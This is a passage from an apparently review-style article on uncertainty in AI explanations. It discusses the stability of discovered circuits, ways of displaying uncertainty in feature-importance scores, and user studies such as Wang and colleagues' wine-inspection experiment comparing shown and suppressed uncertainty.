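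They counted a failure only if the loss exceeded the noise from a limited test set. This threshold doesn't account for noise in finding the circuit. A second circuit found on new prompts from the same variant might also do worse than the first, as the extractions by Makou and colleagues suggest. Some of the 86 one-way failures could therefore be ordinary variation, though a drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is too large to dismiss easily.

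Faithfulness can also exaggerate differences on single prompts, because it divides the circuit's change in preference by the full model's. If the model's preference changes by 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.3, faithfulness is 3. If they change by 3.0 and 3.2, it is 1.07, although the gap is 0.2 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extremely poor scores came from prompts on which the full model's preference barely changed.

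### Telling noise from real variation

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image transformers, found that circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew, so at least some of the instability came from sampling. But this doesn't rule out different mechanisms for different inputs, because an average over several mechanisms also becomes more stable with more data.

Suppose edge A has an effect of 0.4 on prompts with one template and 0 on prompts with another, and the templates are equally common. Edge B's effect averages 0.2 under both templates, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts. Both edges then have an overall mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so they will have about the same selection frequency at any cut-off, and both frequencies will approach 0% or 100% as the data grow. Only separate averages for each template show that A matters for half the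 prompts.

Redundant routes could also explain why discovered circuits are unstable. Méloux and colleagues point out that the data may not identify a unique circuit even with unlimited prompts. They add that unstable circuits are consistent with this but don't prove it. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

| Test | Too few prompts | Interchangeable routes | Different mechanisms |
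|---|---|---|---|
| Use many more prompts | Circuits converge | Circuits may keep differing | Circuits converge on a mixture |
| Compare overlap within and between templates | About equal | About equal | Higher within a template |
| Run one template's circuit on another template | As good as a repeat from the same template | As good as a repeat from the same template | Worse than a repeat |

Repeating the search using the same template is essential, because otherwise we can't tell whether results from two templates differ because of the templates or because two searches usually differ.

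The findings conflict partly because the researchers varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, which is unlikely to require a different method. Wu and colleagues changed the structure of the sentence, and Rai and colleagues changed structure, difficulty or subject matter. A model could easily copy rare and common words the same way but use different methods to find the subject of a short sentence and a long one.

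Rai and colleagues propose clustering the prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each cluster. Their method doesn't require knowing the templates. Because noisy scores can also form clusters, they treat the clusters as hypotheses and test whether each circuit works better on its own cluster than on the others.

Exact patching is also practical once a search has reduced the number of candidate edges. Checking only the 464 edges that Méloux and colleagues found in at least one Greater-Than circuit would take about 1.4% as many runs as checking all 32,491. Averaging the exact effects separately for each template would show whether an edge with a selection frequency of 62% has a modest effect on all prompts or a large effect on some, and each average would have its own standard error.

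## What people do when importance is shown with its uncertainty

Readers may ignore an interval, misread it, or use it to defend an existing opinion, even if its coverage is perfect. Few experiments have looked at this. In their review of 92 papers, Förster and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how uncertainty affects users' trust, reliance or decisions, whether or not they are told about it. The BayesLIME masking study included 31 people, but none of them saw an interval.

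### Ways to display a spread

For the loan applicant whose income scored 0.30, debts 0.21 and savings 0.17, a bank could print a ± number after each score or draw the scores as bars with error bars. Both formats encourage readers to check whether the ranges overlap, and here that check would wrongly suggest that income's lead over debts could easily be noise.

A violin plot replaces the error bar with a shape that is widest at the most probable values. It can show a lopsided distribution, but it takes practice to read. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw of the scores. Debts would outrank savings in about 79% of the frames, so the viewer sees how reliable the order is. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found that people judged the reliability of an ordering better from these animations than from error bars or violin plots.

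Uncertainty is harder to show on saliency maps and highlighted text, because colour already represents the score. The spam-detection display described earlier uses the border of each word to show the interval's width. Fading the uncertain words would be simpler, but readers couldn't tell whether a faint word was unimportant or poorly measured. Rescaling causes a similar confusion in BetaExplainer's drawings, where it can make nearly equal weights look very different.

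A designer can also leave out the most uncertain features. *FADO* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating the causal effects of features, gives some support for this. It uses 100 bootstrap resamples to measure the spread in each feature's estimated effect, and the correlation between these spreads and the actual errors ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 across the test settings. Dropping the features with the widest spreads steadily reduced the average error of those that remained, while dropping features at random did not. But a reader of the shorter list may assume that a missing feature doesn't matter, when it could be the most important one. Listing the omitted features by name would avoid this.

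### Noisy measurements and suppressed scores

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) reports the most direct experiment on showing importance with its uncertainty, which in this study comes from measurement error. If a sensor reads a wine's alcohol content as 11% but could be off by half a percentage point, the importance of alcohol is uncertain even when the model and the explainer are fixed.

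Wang and colleagues start with LIME, where each feature's score is its weight *w* in the linear fit times its value *x*. If the value is uncertain by ε, the score becomes *w*(*x* ± ε). With a weight of 2, an error of 0.5 in the alcohol reading changes its score by 1. They draw many hypothetical readings from the error distribution, compute the scores for each, and display the spread. They call this technique Show.

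Their second technique, Suppress, changes the scores themselves. It adds a penalty to LIME's fit:

Σ *c*(*x*)[*f*(*x*) − *w*·*x*]² + λ Σ σ*ⱼ*²*wⱼ*²

The first sum is LIME's usual error, with weights *c*(*x*). In the second, σ*ⱼ* is the standard deviation of the error in feature *j*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature with no measurement error has no penalty, and doubling σ*ⱼ* quadruples the penalty on feature *j*. The fit therefore shrinks the weights of noisy features and adjusts the other weights to compensate. In one example, the alcohol and vinegar readings were uncertain and the other three readings were exact.

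| Property | Score before suppression | Score after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphur dioxide | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Total | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Alcohol had by far the largest score before suppression, but sulphur dioxide ranked first afterwards. The model didn't change, so a reader who saw only the second column would be wrong about which property the model relies on most.

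Wang and colleagues defend suppression by arguing that an explanation should hold up if a repeat measurement of the wine gives a slightly different reading. In simulations, they compared the explanation's output on noisy readings with the model's output on the original readings. Suppression often reduced the gap, especially where the unsuppressed explanation fitted poorly. But an explanation scores better on this measure if it ignores noise that the model itself responds to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may wrongly conclude that the noisy features hardly affect the model, and they recommend showing the unsuppressed scores as the main explanation.

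A more accurate version of suppression applies the penalty while training the model, so that the model actually relies less on noisy inputs and the smaller scores in the explanation are true. This requires access to the training process. Wang and colleagues didn't use it in their user studies because it would also have changed the predictions.

### Twelve interviews about wine

In both user studies, participants played quality inspectors who had to accept wines with a score above 50 and reject the rest. A system predicted each score from five chemical properties. Many people in an online pilot couldn't read violin plots, so Wang and colleagues switched to a table with a bar for each property and a ± number giving half the width of a 90% interval.

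In initial interviews, 12 people recruited through a university mailing list thought aloud as they used different versions of the system. Most understood that noisy readings lead to uncertain scores, and several liked seeing where the uncertainty in the total came from. They used the ± numbers in very different ways. Two people who wanted to be cautious lowered their estimates towards the bottom of the range, while another raised his towards the top because the wine had a chance of passing.

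One woman used the interval to overrule the system. According to the background information, low vinegar taint improves a wine, but the system gave a wine with low taint a vinegar score of −0.1 ± 1.0. She treated the upper end of the range, +0.9, as a reason to add a point to her estimate. The interval included positive scores, but it was no more evidence for +0.9 than for −1.1.

Another participant counted the same uncertainty twice. He had already seen the ± for the total score, and when the system also showed a ± for each property, he became less certain about the wine, even though these numbers only divided up the uncertainty in the total. The ± numbers for the properties also don't sum to the one for the total, because independent uncertainties add as squares, and this puzzled another participant.

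### The experiment with 131 people

Wang and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 270 people who attempted it, 147 passed a screening quiz, and the researchers analyzed data from 131. Each participant judged 15 wines with each of two versions of the system, chosen at random from five: no explanation, plain scores, Show, Suppress, and a combination of the two that displays the uncertainty left after suppression. Every version gave the uncertainty of the readings and of the total score, so Show added only the uncertainty of each property's contribution to what plain scores provided.

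The ratings in the table run from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). "Similar" means no significant difference from plain scores.

| Measure | Plain scores | Show | Suppress | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | similar | similar |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | similar | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | similar | 2.26 | 2.30 |
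| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | similar | 1.74 | similar |

Showing the uncertainty made people about 20% slower without improving their decisions or their opinion of the system. It did not significantly reduce trust, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to.

Suppression made people trust the system more, but the evidence that it improved their decisions is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that Suppress significantly increased the number of correct decisions compared with plain scores, yet their summary of the results lists the two as not significantly different. Decision quality, measured as the distance between a participant's estimate and the wine's true score, was better in every version with an explanation than in the one without. Both kinds of suppression also did about 10% better than Show on this measure, but none of the three differed significantly from plain scores.

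The design also favoured suppression, because the system's prediction was on the correct side of 50 in every case, so anything that made people follow the system would also make them more accurate. Participants who saw suppressed scores moved closer to the system's estimates. In some of the interviews, the suppressed total was also further above 50 than the original, which made the right answer easier to see. Wang and colleagues expect that the combined version would lead people to trust wrong predictions too, and leave that test to future work.

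Suppression also made people feel more certain, although the measurements were no better. Their stated uncertainty about a wine was 1.21 times the system's original figure with plain scores and 0.97 times with Suppress.

People's tolerance of uncertainty may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, participants who were more tolerant of uncertainty stayed within about 2.1 points of the system's score when they saw Show, while less tolerant participants differed from it by about 3.6. Opposite reactions could therefore average out to an effect near zero.

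### Doubt about the prediction

Many studies that combine explanations with uncertainty do not test the effect of showing uncertainty in the importance scores. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000. Participants answered, saw the model's advice and then answered again. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw the probability the model gave that prediction, a third also saw how reliable the model was for each class, and a fourth saw all of this plus SHAP importance scores. The SHAP scores had no intervals, so the experiment tests the effect of uncertainty about the prediction, not about the importance scores.

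The model was right in 75% of cases, so participants had to decide when to overrule it. Showing its confidence was enough for people to do better than the model alone. They gained most when they were unsure and the model was confident. Adding importance scores didn't raise accuracy further, but it improved people's understanding of the model, including how well they identified its most influential features. When both the person and the model were confident, the group with explanations became slightly less accurate after seeing the advice, which Papantonis and Belle suggest may reflect over-reliance.

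The results don't carry over to intervals on importance, because uncertainty about a prediction and uncertainty about its explanation call for different responses. If the prediction that an applicant will repay is uncertain, a loan officer has reason to examine the application again. If only the relative importance of her income and her debts is uncertain, the officer may accept the prediction but should be careful about telling her which one decided it. In a small study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for visualising how features interact, one participant initially mistook the uncertainty of the explanation for that of the prediction, even though all the participants had extensive machine-learning experience.

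Recent experiments have come close to testing intervals on importance. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy figures alone with accuracy figures plus a visual map of uncertainty in a study of 196 participants. The map marks images that the model is unsure about or that an attacker could easily manipulate. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) showed one group feature importance scores, but the intervals went to a different group, which saw counterfactual explanations with a range of values instead of a single one. Counterfactual explanations describe how an input would have to change to alter the prediction. The experiment did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for single-value counterfactuals.

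### Should explanations include the spread?

The main argument for showing the spread is that a plain ranking looks equally reliable from top to bottom. Goldwasser and Hooker's test couldn't verify which feature ranked first on more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs. A loan officer who sees only the ranked list can't tell this.

Showing uncertainty may make readers trust everything less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. A useful display would make people doubt the wrong explanations more than the right ones. Förster and colleagues suggest that moderate uncertainty could encourage reflection, while too much could lead people to dismiss accurate advice. They also point out that most experiments have measured only short-term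 effects. With practice, people might read the extra numbers faster or start ignoring them.

A more serious objection is that an interval makes an unchecked number look more trustworthy. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) tested how uncertainty in the inputs or the model's parameters affects explanations, and found that explanation methods often fail to propagate it reliably. FADO's intervals are not calibrated either, although their widths help to identify the worst estimates. A reader who sees "90%" beside a range can't tell that such ranges contain the true value only half the time, and may trust the explanation more than one with no interval. Where only the relative widths have passed a test, labelling scores as more or less reliable would be safer than printing a percentage.

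The wine experiment is weak evidence against showing the spread, because inspectors could make the right decision without knowing which property mattered most. The spread should be more useful when someone has to act on the ranking. Suppose an analyst can investigate either debts or savings, and gains 100 only if she picks the more important one. Investigating debts costs 70 and savings 10. If she is certain that debts matters more, she expects a profit of 30 from debts and a loss of 10 from savings. But if the chance that debts matters more is 79%, the expected profits are 9 for debts and 11 for savings, so she should choose savings. If the costs were equal, she would choose debts either way, and reading the spread would only take up her time.

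An experiment could use choices like these to test whether people benefit from seeing the spread. Zhu and colleagues designed their evaluation of interval-valued SHAP from a practitioner's viewpoint, but its four questions are about how the scores behave and don't address how people respond to them. A user study could give analysts intervals with known coverage, include some wrong rankings, and compare the analysts' profits with those of a group that saw only the scores.
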